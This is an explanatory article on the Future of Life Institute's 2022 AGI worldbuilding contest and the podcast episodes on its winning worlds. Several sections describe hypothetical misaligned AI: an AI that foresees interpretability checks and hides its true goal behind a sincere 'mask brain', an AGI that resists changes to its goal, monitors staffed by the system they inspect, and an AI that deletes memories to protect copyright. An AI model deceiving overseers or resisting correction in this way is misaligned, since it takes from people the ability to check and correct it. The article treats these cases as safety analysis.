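# "Imagine A World": the Future of Life Institute's podcast on hopeful futures with AGI, and the 2022 contest behind it

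## The 2022 contest and the podcast made from it

*Imagine A World* is an eight-episode podcast about imagined futures in which people live well alongside very advanced artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, released it between 5 September and 17 October 2023, with Guillaume Riesen as host. Each episode covers one winning entry from a contest that FLI ran in 2022. Entrants had to describe the world of 2045 in detail, assuming that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2040 and that nothing had gone badly wrong.

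The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its purpose as reducing catastrophic risk and existential risk, which means threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. Its main concerns are AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, and it makes grants, runs public outreach and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. The contest came out of a less familiar side of its work. FLI's announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, says that reducing risk is only half of the mission, and that the other half is getting powerful technologies used for the benefit of all life.

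### Terms

Worldbuilding is a fiction writer's term for inventing a story's setting, including its history, politics, technology and rules. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, FLI's executive vice-president, explained it with *Star Wars*. Faster-than-light travel is easy in that universe, but AI is apparently hard, since the robots only reach human level, and a viewer would be surprised to see something from *Star Trek* there. FLI wanted to apply the method to our own world, and each entry in its contest is called a "worldbuild".

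Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, gave entrants a slightly stricter definition, AI at least as good as a human in every task. Narrow AI does particular tasks well, such as playing chess or driving a car, but lacks the full range of human abilities. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes it more simply as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". It could also be many weaker systems that outperform humans by working together, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined*.

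Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it may be fast or slow. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each improved version does the same. One commenter under the launch post defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over eight years, or grows about 9% a year, before it ever doubles over two. The speed matters for this contest because a world five years past AGI looks familiar only if takeoff is slow or somebody has held it back.

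Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to want, or reliably try to do, what people want of it. Making a system more capable does not solve this problem. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a factory AI turns all the matter in the world into paperclips because its objective was to make paperclips. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a system knows or intends by studying its internal workings, which is one way to check whether an AI is aligned before people rely on it.

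### Seven facts about 2045

Every entry had to accept the same ground rules:

1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
4. The US, the EU and China have kept up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
6. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, although problems remain.
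7. The world is not a dystopia, and the future looks bright.

Yelizarova said that FLI chose 2045 because most people alive today could expect to see it, which discourages entrants from reinventing everything. Aguirre explained that, among the rules on geopolitics, the fourth excludes both a world government and a world split into countless small powers, while the sixth excludes a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills half of humanity. The general idea was to make AI the one big change and keep the rest of the world fairly close to the present. An organiser replying to critics under the launch post called this "varying one thing at a time" and said it was not a claim about what was most likely.

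Aguirre admitted that the rules were in tension. Machines that can do most intellectual work would greatly raise productivity and speed up invention, yet the rules required the balance of world power in 2045 to look much like that of 2022. He expected entrants to resolve this by explaining both how people kept control of AGI and why it had not changed the world beyond recognition. FLI made a similar point in a note added to the launch post in January 2022, explaining that the rules were meant to make entrants consider exactly how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives. Some readers thought the rules contradicted one another outright, a dispute covered later.

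The rules required every entrant to assume that AGI turned out well, but let them decide how that happened. No entry can therefore be evidence that it will. An entry can offer a chain of events, and readers can judge whether each event would lead to the next.

On its official contest page, *Worldbuilding competition*, FLI asked for worlds that were believable and internally consistent but did not have to follow the most probable course of events. Entrants could therefore assume several fortunate turns, provided that each could really happen. Aguirre acknowledged that the real 2045 would not look like any of the entries. But he argued that people with no goal do not know what to work towards, and he compared a society that imagines only disasters to a parent who thinks only of the accidents that might happen to a child. Such a parent may keep the child safe, he said, but will miss the opportunities.

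### What entrants had to submit

An entry had four parts, which FLI wanted to fit together. For example, an institution from the timeline might appear in one of the stories.

The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events (such as an invention or a treaty) and one data point (such as a rise in GDP) for each year. FLI disqualified timelines that covered fewer than ten years and marked down those with gaps. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) contains one entry's timeline and the video that served as its media piece.

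The second part was a pair of short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. Aguirre thought the stories gave worldbuilding an advantage over abstract forecasting. A writer who puts a character in a self-driving car, for example, soon has to decide who owns it and whether it spies on its passengers.

Third came answers to fourteen set questions, most of them limited to 250 words. Four of these matter most for judging the worlds:

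- How has AGI stayed safe and under control, "at least so far"?
- Is one AI system much more powerful than all the others, or are there a few such systems, or many of comparable strength?
- How did the world avoid AI arms races and wars?
- Is wealth more or less equally distributed than in 2022, and how did that come about? (Entrants had to answer in terms of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything.)

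The remaining questions covered national decision-making in the US, the EU and China, the regulation of new technologies, a problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, a new technology other than AI, a sector that AI had transformed, the life expectancy of rich and poor, human rights in the US and in one other country, and the ways in which people find fulfilment. The winning worlds all cover medicine, rights and leisure because FLI asked about those topics. Entrants had fewer than 250 words to explain how humanity kept AGI safe, which is little room for a problem that researchers have not solved.

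The last part was an original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, a song or a video of up to five minutes.

### Why FLI ran it, and what it offered

According to the launch post, FLI wanted to get people thinking more positively about the future, find ideas for its own policy work and projects, meet possible collaborators outside its existing network (especially creative people), and improve its messaging.

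The second aim had a precedent in the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a 2019 worldbuilding meeting where FLI brought together 40 or 50 people under fairly similar ground rules. Participants came up with AI assistants that owe their users a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, as a lawyer or doctor must. According to Aguirre, that idea led to two published papers, and he doubted that FLI would have arrived at it otherwise.

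The messaging aim rests on FLI's argument that vivid pictures of disaster make people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome and overlook its probability, so that they may come to oppose a technology altogether. Telling them that the risk can be reduced does not help much, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. They need a picture of what they could gain, and FLI thought too few people had tried to provide one. Yelizarova kept the ambition modest, saying "We're not trying to push utopia" in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

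Entries opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. FLI counted 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists in May, and FLI put those entries online and invited the public to comment before the final ranking. At this stage Wagner wrote a guide to the finalists, *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, and was open about favouring the entry from Wagner's own team. The results were due on 15 June but came at about the end of the month. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced them on 1 July.

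Sources give different totals for the prize money: "$100,000+" in the launch post, "up to $100,000" on the contest page and up to $140,000 in IEEE Spectrum. FLI listed prizes of $20,000 for the winner, $10,000 for each of two second-place entries, $2,000 for each of five third-place entries and $1,000 for each of ten fourth-place entries. The judges could also give up to five extra awards of $2,000, which would bring the total to $70,000. The gap probably comes from a bonus for teams. Aguirre said that prizes would grow with team size, so that a team of five would get double. If every prize were doubled, the total would be $140,000.

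If prizes could at most double, FLI paid at least $20,000 less than that maximum, because Mako Yass is the only person credited with the world that won first prize. Two of the top eight teams had five or more members and so qualified for at least double their prize, which raises the minimum. Under the announced rules, the total payout would therefore have been between $72,000 and $120,000, if FLI awarded all ten fourth prizes.

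### The eight episodes

The podcast covers the eight worlds that won first, second or third prize. FLI calls these "the eight winning entries", but other entries won fourth prize and got no episode.

| Date (2023) | World | Question in the episode's title | Guests | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Peace Through Prophecy | What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate? | Jackson Wagner, Holly Oatley | Second |
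| 5 September | Crossing Points | What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way? | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke | Third (second in the show notes) |
| 12 September | Core Central | What if global challenges led to a more centralized world? | John Burden, Henry Shevlin | Second |
| 19 September | Digital Nations | What if we developed digital nations untethered to geography? | Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande | Third |
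| 26 September | To Light | What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever? | Mako Yass | First |
| 3 October | AI for the People | What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals? | Chi Rainer Bornfree | Third |
| 10 October | Hall of Mirrors | What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality? | Michael Vassar | Third |
| 17 October | Computing Counsel | What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions? | Mark L | Third |

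The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives two different placings for "Crossing Points". Its show notes call it a second-place entry, but Riesen introduces it on air as a third-place winner. Riesen is almost certainly right, because FLI had announced two second prizes and both went to other entries. The show notes list "Peace Through Prophecy" as one second-place winner, and CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports that "Core Central" was the other. Counting "Crossing Points" as a third-place winner also gives exactly five third prizes, the number planned. The Cambridge notice calls the "Core Central" world "Meraki", and a later CSER notice lists Lara Mani as a third guest on the "Core Central" episode.

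Episodes last about an hour. The "Crossing Points" episode opens with a clip of a guest talking, then an announcer introduces the series and Riesen describes the world and its makers. Short narrated passages break up the interview that follows. Riesen asks how the team met, how people in their imagined 2045 find fulfilment, who gets to use AGI and how countries find an outlet for their rivalries. He later turns from the fiction to ask Czech and Hanschke, as researchers, about data privacy, diversity in AI development and the threat to creative jobs. Towards the end he asks which parts of their world they would most like popular media to take up.

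He is a friendly interviewer, and in this episode he asks his guests to explain their ideas far more often than to defend them. The conversation therefore gives a good sense of what the team had in mind but does little to test whether their world would work.

FLI does not endorse the worlds either. The announcer says at the start, and FLI repeats in the show notes, that the ideas are not FLI's positions. The series description adds that "FLI is not endorsing any one idea". FLI asks listeners to consider whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer.

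Contest entries closed more than seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the podcast episodes came out nine months or more after the release. The guests had designed their worlds before most people had used a chatbot of that kind, and some of them revised their views on air. On "Crossing Points", however, one guest cited ChatGPT in support of the team's original picture of AGI as rare and very expensive to run. It had apparently cost $100 million to train, and the guest said it was "nowhere close to AGI yet".

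## Three worlds that depend on a single AGI

Three of the eight winning worlds have exactly one AGI in 2045. No rival system can restrain it if it goes wrong, so each entrant has to explain either how people came to trust it or how they keep it confined. In Mako Yass's "To Light" and the Cambridge team's "Core Central", the AGI plays a large part in running human affairs. In "Hall of Mirrors", by Michael Vassar's team, the AGI's keepers let it write music and a few books.

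### "To Light"

Yass assumes that machine learning systems naturally tend towards agency, meaning that they make their own decisions, set their own strategies and seek the power to carry them out. He calls this assumption the naturalness of agency. Developers who keep training stronger systems would then one day get a system with agency abruptly, whether they meant to or not, and could no longer turn it off. Yass told Riesen in the Future of Life Institute's interview that people usually get new things wrong the first time, and that in this case they would not get a second attempt. He also expects little warning, as he thought it likely that AGI far beyond human ability would follow about four years after self-driving cars, with no long period of roughly human-level robots in between.

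Riesen asked why intelligence and agency had to arrive together. Yass replied that it would be good news if they did not, because people could use a very intelligent system with no desire for power to work out how to build an aligned one. He designed his world to survive the hard case, in which agency arrives suddenly, so its happy ending does not depend on the two arriving together.

The design centres on a test that Yass named "demoncatting", from "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory". It works like this:

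1. Before AGI exists, researchers build tools that find where a system stores its knowledge and decode the format. The tools look for a web of relations that only one set of facts could fit. Given enough statements such as "A is B", "C is B" and "A is above C", the only reading that works may be that A is the sky, C is the ocean and B is blue.
2. Researchers find the process by which the system puts questions to itself, and use it to insert their own. The system does not know that anyone else is asking, so it should answer as truthfully as it answers itself.
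3. They ask what it expects to happen after its release. Yass suggested crude physical questions, such as how many human-shaped skeletons it expects to find in the solar system in a thousand years, because these require little shared language.
4. If the answers are alarming, they take them to world leaders.

Riesen gave the example of a research team reporting that a new AI system predicts humans will go extinct within 50 years of its release. In Yass's world, findings like this frighten governments into forming the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, which every advanced AI laboratory has to join. Its researchers build an aligned AGI together in secure virtual spaces. Yass also hopes that virtual reality will make an arms race very hard to run, because people can meet a rival's staff as easily as their own colleagues. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of their waking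 hours in virtual reality, wearing ordinary-sized glasses.

Yass needs the test to produce a clear, frightening answer some of the time, which would be enough to get governments to act. He does not rely on it to show that an AI is safe, which it cannot do. Even a frightening answer needs some interpretation. An AI might predict that there will be no human bodies in a thousand years because people will have chosen to live in some other form. For this reason, Yass named the test after cataclysms, which can be good, and avoided the word "catastrophic".

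Yass acknowledged that the test could fail. It has to bypass the part of the system that communicates with outsiders, and he thought this might be very difficult with large language models, which learn to lie before they learn to care what is true. In his worst case, an AI foresees the inspection and builds a "mask brain", a large, readable mind that sincerely believes it has a duty to humanity, while a small hidden part keeps the original goal and waits. The mask would answer researchers' questions honestly and reassuringly, but its answers would not reveal the hidden goal. Yass had no solution to this.

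Yass expected that developing the test would in practice be the same project as interpretability research. He needed only a readout of what a system believes, not a complete account of how it works. Tools that work some of the time might be good enough, since the test only has to catch one alarming expectation. But governments would have to halt their own AI programmes based on such a reading, and any government that did not want to stop could fairly object that the tools are unreliable.

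Yass was less sure about the politics than about the test. Riesen asked what would make researchers look for bad news about their own systems. Yass answered that none of them wants to die, but conceded that this does not always influence what organisations decide. He added that vast public funding for alignment work inside every AI laboratory "would be nice". He thought the world probably could not build a truly global alliance yet, and offered his plan as one potential solution, with no guarantee that it would work.

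After the alliance succeeds, the AGI dissolves into humanity and nobody rules. Yass reasons that an AI that cared about people's interests would immediately hand control back to them. That leaves open what the AI should do when people want different things. Yass looks to cooperative bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different aims can reach agreement, which he thinks researchers need to develop much further and quickly. In the story, a convention settles the question after a week of relaxed discussion, which Yass has since said was a joke.

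Wealth is almost perfectly equal, because every person receives the same share of humanity's future resources. Yass did not claim to know exactly how this would work. He hoped the distribution would stay fair on its own if everyone started out equal and had the best possible financial advice, but he left open whether it would need continuing redistribution.

The alliance's success also leads to Brightmoss, an AI-designed pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. Dove-shaped drones deliver it for free. The pill is a living organism that stays in the body. Yass expected this to scare people, so he chose a gentle name. Some people refuse it and live in low-technology communities, where they call it "Apophys", after a flesh-eating fungus. In a comment under Wagner's guide to the finalists, Yass explained that the fungus story is false within the fiction. The story came from early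 amateur analyses, and the communities kept repeating it after others had debunked it.

These refusals are the biggest problem left in the world of "To Light". Yass told Riesen that a good future has to leave room for people who refuse, but that each of their deaths is a tragedy, so the others keep trying to persuade them. He thought very few people would live this way and regretted not making that clear in the entry. A stranger option is "tempering", which moves a human mind into a stronger and more flexible form. Yass said he had no concrete mechanism in mind for it.

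### "Core Central"

Governments in "To Light" cooperate because they are afraid. In "Core Central", people become afraid earlier, when a series of runaway AI systems pushes them into research on control and alignment. According to CSER, alignment funding grows vastly from the late 2020s, and this matters more than any later safeguard. Governments then adopt the finished AGI one after another because it makes their countries better off.

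The seven researchers wanted their AGI to be more than a larger version of existing AI, so they based it on the human brain. Engineers work out the brain's general pattern of connections, without copying any particular person's mind, and use it as a base design that they then train and align. The AGI's central part, Core Central, runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, under an unclaimed stretch of Antarctica. It directs continental and regional Cores, along with others that specialise in fields such as health or education. These Cores need some independence because signals take time to cross the planet, and a very fast mind would find the wait agonising. The researchers modelled this arrangement on the octopus, which has a large part of its nervous system in its arms. Most people rarely notice the Cores and deal instead with Avatars, more familiar AI characters who work as teachers,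 doctors, therapists and diplomats.

John Burden and Henry Shevlin, who spoke for the team in the Future of Life Institute's interview, argued for having only one AGI because two with slightly different values could come into conflict even if both meant well, with humanity caught between them. The argument applies to AGIs that act on their own in the world, so chatbots and other familiar AI tools remain available from other makers.

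The main safeguard is intent analysis, a way of finding out what an AI is trying to do. Following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the team asks only that the AI try to do what people want, and hopes that its abilities will let it succeed. Checking the goal alone would not be enough, because a goal that sounds harmless can lead to a harmful plan. Burden and Shevlin discussed an imaginary AI whose goal is to protect copyright. It removes unlicensed music from the internet, realises that people also carry music in their heads, and begins deleting their memories. People who could read that plan in advance would reject it.

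The team does not explain how anyone would read such a plan. Burden and Shevlin acknowledged that the technical specifications do not exist, and Riesen linked the method to the AGI's origin in brain simulation. That link is weak, since nobody can reliably read a person's plans from a brain either. Yass proposes a procedure, whereas "Core Central" mostly just names what it needs. "Core Central" also has the same weak point, because an AI could deceive itself and sincerely hold a harmless intention while working toward a different goal. Secret tests probably would not fix this, because the testers would have to fool something that may be smarter than they are.

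Once the system is running, a United Nations agency called the Preservation and Alignment Organisation monitors it. About 10,000 people at the agency work with parts of the AI to check that each Core stays aligned and that Core Central takes the values of many cultures into account. If a Core goes wrong, Core Central removes it. Burden and Shevlin stressed that the agency can only preserve alignment that already exists. An AGI that began with the wrong goal would resist any attempt to change that goal, since a new one would stop it from achieving the original.

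The agency's independence is also doubtful. The AI founded it, and some of its officers are Avatars, which, according to CSER, constantly receive instructions from the system they are inspecting. If Core Central were misaligned from the start, those officers would be working for it.

Living standards visibly improve in countries that bring the Cores into their administration, and their neighbours follow suit. Leaders find it hard to refuse something that so plainly helps their people, and by 2043 every government has joined. Burden and Shevlin expected dictators to lose power in the process, which makes it odd that every dictator signs up within a few years of AGI. One of the two also admitted to being unsure how to feel about the pressure on countries that stay out.

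Near the end of the timeline, the world is about to vote on merging all countries into one. The guests compared this to the European Union becoming a federation after its economies and cultures have already grown together. Ending the story before the merger also keeps it closer to the contest's ground rules, which required a balance of power between the US, the EU and China. Some people in the story want their own local AI systems, even if these are less intelligent, and the team leaves that dispute unresolved.

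The Cores, which collect data on a large scale and help to write policy, already hold much of the real power. The guests thought that a single structure would make it easier to deal with shared dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, but that it could also become totalitarian. Their answer is a balance in which people keep the AI in check while it restrains the worst of human behaviour. They assumed that people could opt out of most data collection, but that those who opt in might get more help from the Cores.

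They also worried about what the Cores would optimise. A measure tends to stop being a good one once an organisation pursues it as a target. Cores that judge laws by gross domestic product, for example, could raise it without making anyone's life more fulfilling. The team hopes the Cores would consider so many things that no single bad measure could mislead them. The guests called the problem very difficult to escape, and adding more measures does not help with things that nobody can measure.

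### "Hall of Mirrors"

Vassar's team does not try to solve alignment. Its AGI, Siren, belongs to the AI laboratory DeepMind, which keeps it in quarantine. The company screens everyone who works with Siren and monitors even people who have only heard its music. It has let Siren write books on a few carefully chosen topics. Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, told Riesen in the Future of Life Institute's interview that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately. Keeping Siren's interests narrow and the public's attention elsewhere delays that outcome, but people will eventually need a more permanent solution.

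The quarantine is easier to maintain because almost nobody outside DeepMind works on AGI. Computing costs are high, experts are rare and politics has damaged funding. Most people also cannot tell Siren apart from the narrow AI around them, and assume that the machines they use every day are already generally intelligent.

That narrow AI causes most of the changes in this world. It could replace nearly all office workers, yet they keep their jobs, which now consist mainly of office politics. It also sorts people into media bubbles. Children drift into whichever set of products reaches them first, unless attentive parents steer them elsewhere. The largest bubble is Chinese and centers on neo-Confucian virtues such as respect for parents. Vassar guessed that hundreds of millions of people elsewhere live in pornographic worlds where AI effectively controls their minds. Daily life is still comfortable,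 with cheap travel, almost free energy and better medicine.

In the United States, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only organisations that can still do anything on a large scale. Elected officials have little influence beyond their own followers. Wealth remains very unequal, but cryptocurrency has made it so hard to trace that kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, most people owe more than they own, and the authorities keep lending to them as a matter of policy. China is better run, with a life expectancy well above 100 and enough clean industry to supply almost everything the world needs.

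Vassar considered this close to the best case. He thought the order he describes was more than 70% likely, and perhaps more than 80% likely, to collapse well before reaching its 2045 form. If it did get that far, he expected it to last a good while, unless Siren got out. In choosing what to include, he tried to avoid assumptions less than about 10% likely, except for merely quirky details.

The rule is looser than it sounds, because a world needs all of its main assumptions to be true at once. To illustrate with figures that are not Vassar's, if a world has four independent assumptions and each has a 30% chance of being true, three times his minimum, the chance that all four are true is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. At 10% each, it would be one in 10,000. For the whole order to have a 30% chance of surviving, the most that Vassar's estimate allows, each assumption would need a probability of about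 74%.

In practice, assumptions are seldom independent, which can improve the odds. A company careful enough to quarantine an AGI is more likely to screen its staff properly. Still, the same multiplication applies to "To Light", where researchers have to decode the AI's knowledge, get a truthful answer, persuade governments and then build an aligned system.

Vassar's definition of AGI is stricter than most: a system that is better than any human at any task anyone can reasonably define. Under this definition, a great deal of very capable AI still counts as narrow. He also gave a more concrete test, saying that in 2045 Siren is the only AI that could do important original mathematics or make even the smallest contribution to physics.

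The mathematical half of that test was out of date less than two years after the episode. In May 2025 the real DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic checks pick the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

Vassar could reply that AlphaEvolve is not an AGI in his sense, because it does not beat every human at every task. But in "Hall of Mirrors", only Siren needs a quarantine, partly because narrow AI cannot do original science. AlphaEvolve would count as narrow AI, yet it had already produced original mathematics. DeepMind, which in the story rations even Siren's songs, published AlphaEvolve's results openly. Vassar's best guess in 2023 was that AGI would come much more slowly than in his story, and that humanity would survive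 for that reason. Original mathematics from a narrow system, 20 years before the story is set, is some evidence against that slow pace, and so against his main reason for hope.

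## Five worlds that depend on new institutions and many AI systems

In the other five winning worlds, people live among several or many AGIs instead of depending on a single machine, and they rely heavily on new institutions to keep the peace. The entrants therefore have to show how institutions untried on this scale would work, and why the people who hold power today would accept them.

### "Peace Through Prophecy"

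The Future of Life Institute's *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?* (2023) presents this world, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, as a story about community, but the plot depends on government. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, took Covid-19 as evidence that today's states could not handle AGI, because most countries failed to stop the pandemic even though experts had warned of one for decades, it spread over months, and cheap measures could have stopped it. In this world, governments improve before they turn to alignment.

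Their main tool is the prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. A contract that pays $1 if a bridge opens on time might trade at 70 cents, which means traders collectively put the chance at about 70%. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading, which also moves the price.

The United States in this world uses such markets to pass laws, a system known as futarchy. Congress debates a weighted index of things worth having, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and traders forecast whether each proposed law would raise or lower it. The usual design, from the economist Robin Hanson, has two markets for every proposal, one assuming it passes and one assuming it fails. If traders expect the index to reach 104 with a housing bill and 101 without it, the bill becomes law automatically, provided it respects rights and is easy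 to understand. The exchange then refunds all trades in the market that assumed the bill would fail.

Liquid democracy lets each voter choose, issue by issue, between voting directly and lending the vote to someone else. Say five people must decide whether to build a tram line. Ana votes yes, while Ben and Ed vote no. Carla trusts Ana on transport and lends her the vote, and Dev lends his to Carla, so it goes to Ana too. The tram wins by three votes to two. Carla can take her vote back next time, or lend it to Ben when the subject is schools. Wagner names liquid democracy alongside futarchy but gives it a much smaller role.

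Towns use quadratic funding, which tops up donations to libraries, parks and small businesses, usually with money from a land tax. The standard formula adds the square roots of all the donations and squares the total. A library with 100 donors who give $1 each would receive $10,000, while one with a single $100 donor would receive $100. Organisers have to scale these sums down to the money they have, but a project with many small donors still receives far more than one that raises the same amount from a single donor.

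Reform begins by accident in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces stop at something like Estonia's online public services, but a few let economic models adjust tax rates, or combine AI with prediction markets. These experiments work better than anyone expected. Neighbouring regions copy them because they want the same growth, and rival countries follow. Each reform makes the next one easier. The EU publishes its new institutions as open-source modules, and Brazil and Indonesia borrow from them.

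However, growth is a poor guide to some kinds of good government. A reform that prevents a disaster does not show up in the growth figures that neighbours compare, and alignment research aims to prevent disasters. Wagner's own timeline fits this worry. In the 2030s, after years of reform, governments nationalise the top AI laboratories and rush AI into their armed forces, still paying little attention to alignment.

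The Flash Crash War of 2038 changes their minds. AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture, and each side's moves set off the other's. For about a day the US and China each believe the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic. As in the stock market's flash crash of 2010, the automated systems react to one another too fast, though none of them has the wrong goals.

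Better-run governments then respond well. Prediction markets and AI-assisted analysts identify alignment as the priority, and in 2040 the powers adopt the Delhi Accords, which have four main parts:

- The top laboratories merge into one Alignment Project, where rival teams attack each other's designs and stack several safety methods on top of one another.
- Governments take over chip factories and supercomputers and ban dangerous research elsewhere.
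- They secure nuclear command systems and the laboratories that can synthesise viruses.
- They cap inequality and the pace of economic growth, so that no country fears losing the race.

By 2045, companies and individuals can use near-human AI over the internet without access to its code. A few slightly superhuman AGIs, with strict limits on their capacity, work in areas such as medicine and safety research.

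The biggest assumption is that governments that forecast well will also make concessions. A market can show that an arms race is dangerous, but China may already know that and still distrust the US. The last part of the Accords is especially demanding because countries that reformed to grow faster than their rivals must now agree to slow down.

One problem with futarchy is that the two markets show what traders expect to accompany a law, which may not be what the law causes. If traders think a stimulus bill will pass only after bad economic news, the forecast for "passes" will be low because of the news, and a helpful bill may fail. *How Markets Price Reality*, a paper from Dalhousie University in Canada, argues that these markets also attach financial incentives to public processes, not just to future events. Someone who has bet on the index would gain by pressuring the officials who calculate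 it. A commenter under Wagner's post cited a 2021 essay in which Vaintrob advised the effective altruism movement not to spend resources on promoting futarchy.

Wagner concedes that humanity "lucks out" in the story, and that in reality nobody can sit and wait for better government to arrive. People have to persuade organisations to try ideas like futarchy, find uses that work and scale them up. That takes so long that these ideas might help greatly by 2070 but not by 2030. Wagner also concedes that even the story's wise, cooperative world might fail to build a safe superintelligence on a short schedule.

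### "Crossing Points"

Wagner's team hopes that institutions can make people collectively wiser. "Crossing Points", by five people living in the UK, expects human nature to stay as it is and looks for arrangements that can accommodate it. AGIs in this world need enormous computing power, so there are few of them, a United Nations consortium regulates them, and their users are mainly governments and large companies. The US and the EU each have AGI "oracles" that help predict the results of policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?*, Elaine Czech and Vanessa Hanschke compared AGI to the state or the economy, which everyone knows about but deals with only in limited settings.

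One AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes so as to reduce tension between countries. Countries then start to compete for control of that AGI. It has foreseen this, and creates a virtual war space to contain the rivalry. Nicol Ogston, the team's civil servant, invented the idea, and Czech pieced it together on air from Ogston's explanation:

1. Two countries in conflict, say Russia and China, fight it out in the virtual space.
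2. Everyone else there holds a share and can put it behind either side.
3. This backing gives each side virtual assets to fight with.
4. Countries that do well win shares in the AGI itself, and with them a say in how to update it.

Riesen thought it sounded like the board game Risk, and Czech compared it to betting on sport and to the original purpose of the Olympics. The Olympics comparison is not encouraging, since countries that compete in them have kept fighting wars. The team doesn't explain why a government that loses the game would accept the result when it still has an army. The prize is also odd, because it lets the best players alter a system that was supposed to be fair to everybody.

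Many democracies in this world adopt a trust index, which Riesen took to be loosely modelled on China's social credit system. The index reduces isolation and makes people trust each other more. Czech and Hanschke did not explain how people earn a score, and discussed who owns the data instead. The entry does describe harms from such systems. People need to be in the database to buy goods or use a passport, and migrants with no data in it face discrimination for being "dataless".

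Household robots cook, clean and harvest vegetables in the attic. Manual work loses its value, and the "manual labour revolution" that follows leads to a wider universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The team drew on the history of home appliances. By its figures, weekly housework fell from almost 60 hours in the 1900s to 18 by 1975, which helped women take paid jobs but left them with new unseen chores, such as keeping the machines working. None of the five is an economist, and Czech and Hanschke said they would want economists to examine whether a country could afford the income.

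A group whose name stands for "heavily unplugged men" rejects the technology and sometimes commits terrorism. Its most extreme members live off the grid. Following Jamie Bartlett's book *Radicals*, the team treats such groups as a symptom of what the status quo is getting wrong. This group complains that nobody can take part in ordinary life without handing over personal data, and the wider public ends up debating data ownership and consent. This is probably the most practical idea in the entry, because a government can investigate a grievance without giving in to the people who plant bombs over it. Czech and Hanschke had fewer ideas about how to prevent the attacks.

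This world depends most on AGI being expensive. A UN consortium can monitor a handful of giant data centres, but if running an AGI became cheap, as computing generally has, the consortium would have to monitor thousands of owners. The war space would also be less effective, since a country that disliked the result could build a rival AGI.

### "Digital Nations"

Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley, who were all based in Kenya when they wrote their entry, imagine countries without land. Whitaker described how this could happen in the Future of Life Institute's *What if we had digital nations untethered to geography?* Online groups gain money and organising power until some matter more to their members than the local council does. Then rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, and the UN agrees to recognise Tonga as a state without territory that can issue passports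 and run a currency. Other online communities ask for the same status, and by 2045 there may be about as many digital nations as there are ordinary ones today, although Whitaker thought fewer than 200 might have real power.

People can belong to several digital nations at once and leave when they like, so each nation has to persuade its members to stay. But a digital nation cannot easily do everything a country does. Somebody still has to police the streets and repair the roads where members live, and the team expects physical states to continue to exist alongside digital ones.

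The podcast emphasized a real parallel to the team's entry. In November 2022, seven months after contest entries closed, Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe announced at the UN climate conference that the Pacific state planned to become a digital nation. Whitaker said that the team learned of this from FLI. Riesen correctly described it on air as a plan, but the show notes say that Tuvalu was the first to "go virtual".

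Tuvalu has since made more progress in law than online. By the end of 2023 it had made 3D scans of its islands and amended its constitution to declare that the state will continue even if the land disappears. Australia recognised that position in a treaty that took effect in August 2024 and lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year move there. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state which loses one of its defining elements does not necessarily stop being a state. These measures protect an existing country, and most Tuvaluans still live on its islands. None of them extends that protection to an online club that never had any land, which the story needs next.

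AGI takes the form of "digital persons". Progress in language models stalls, and engineers build humanlike AI by replacing the standard computer design, which separates memory from processing, with one closer to a brain. Whitaker doubted that systems like ChatGPT could do more than recombine their training data. He proposed testing this by giving one everything known in 1905 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity. AlphaEvolve's original mathematics is evidence against such a strict limit, and Whitaker himself would not bet on the new computer design.

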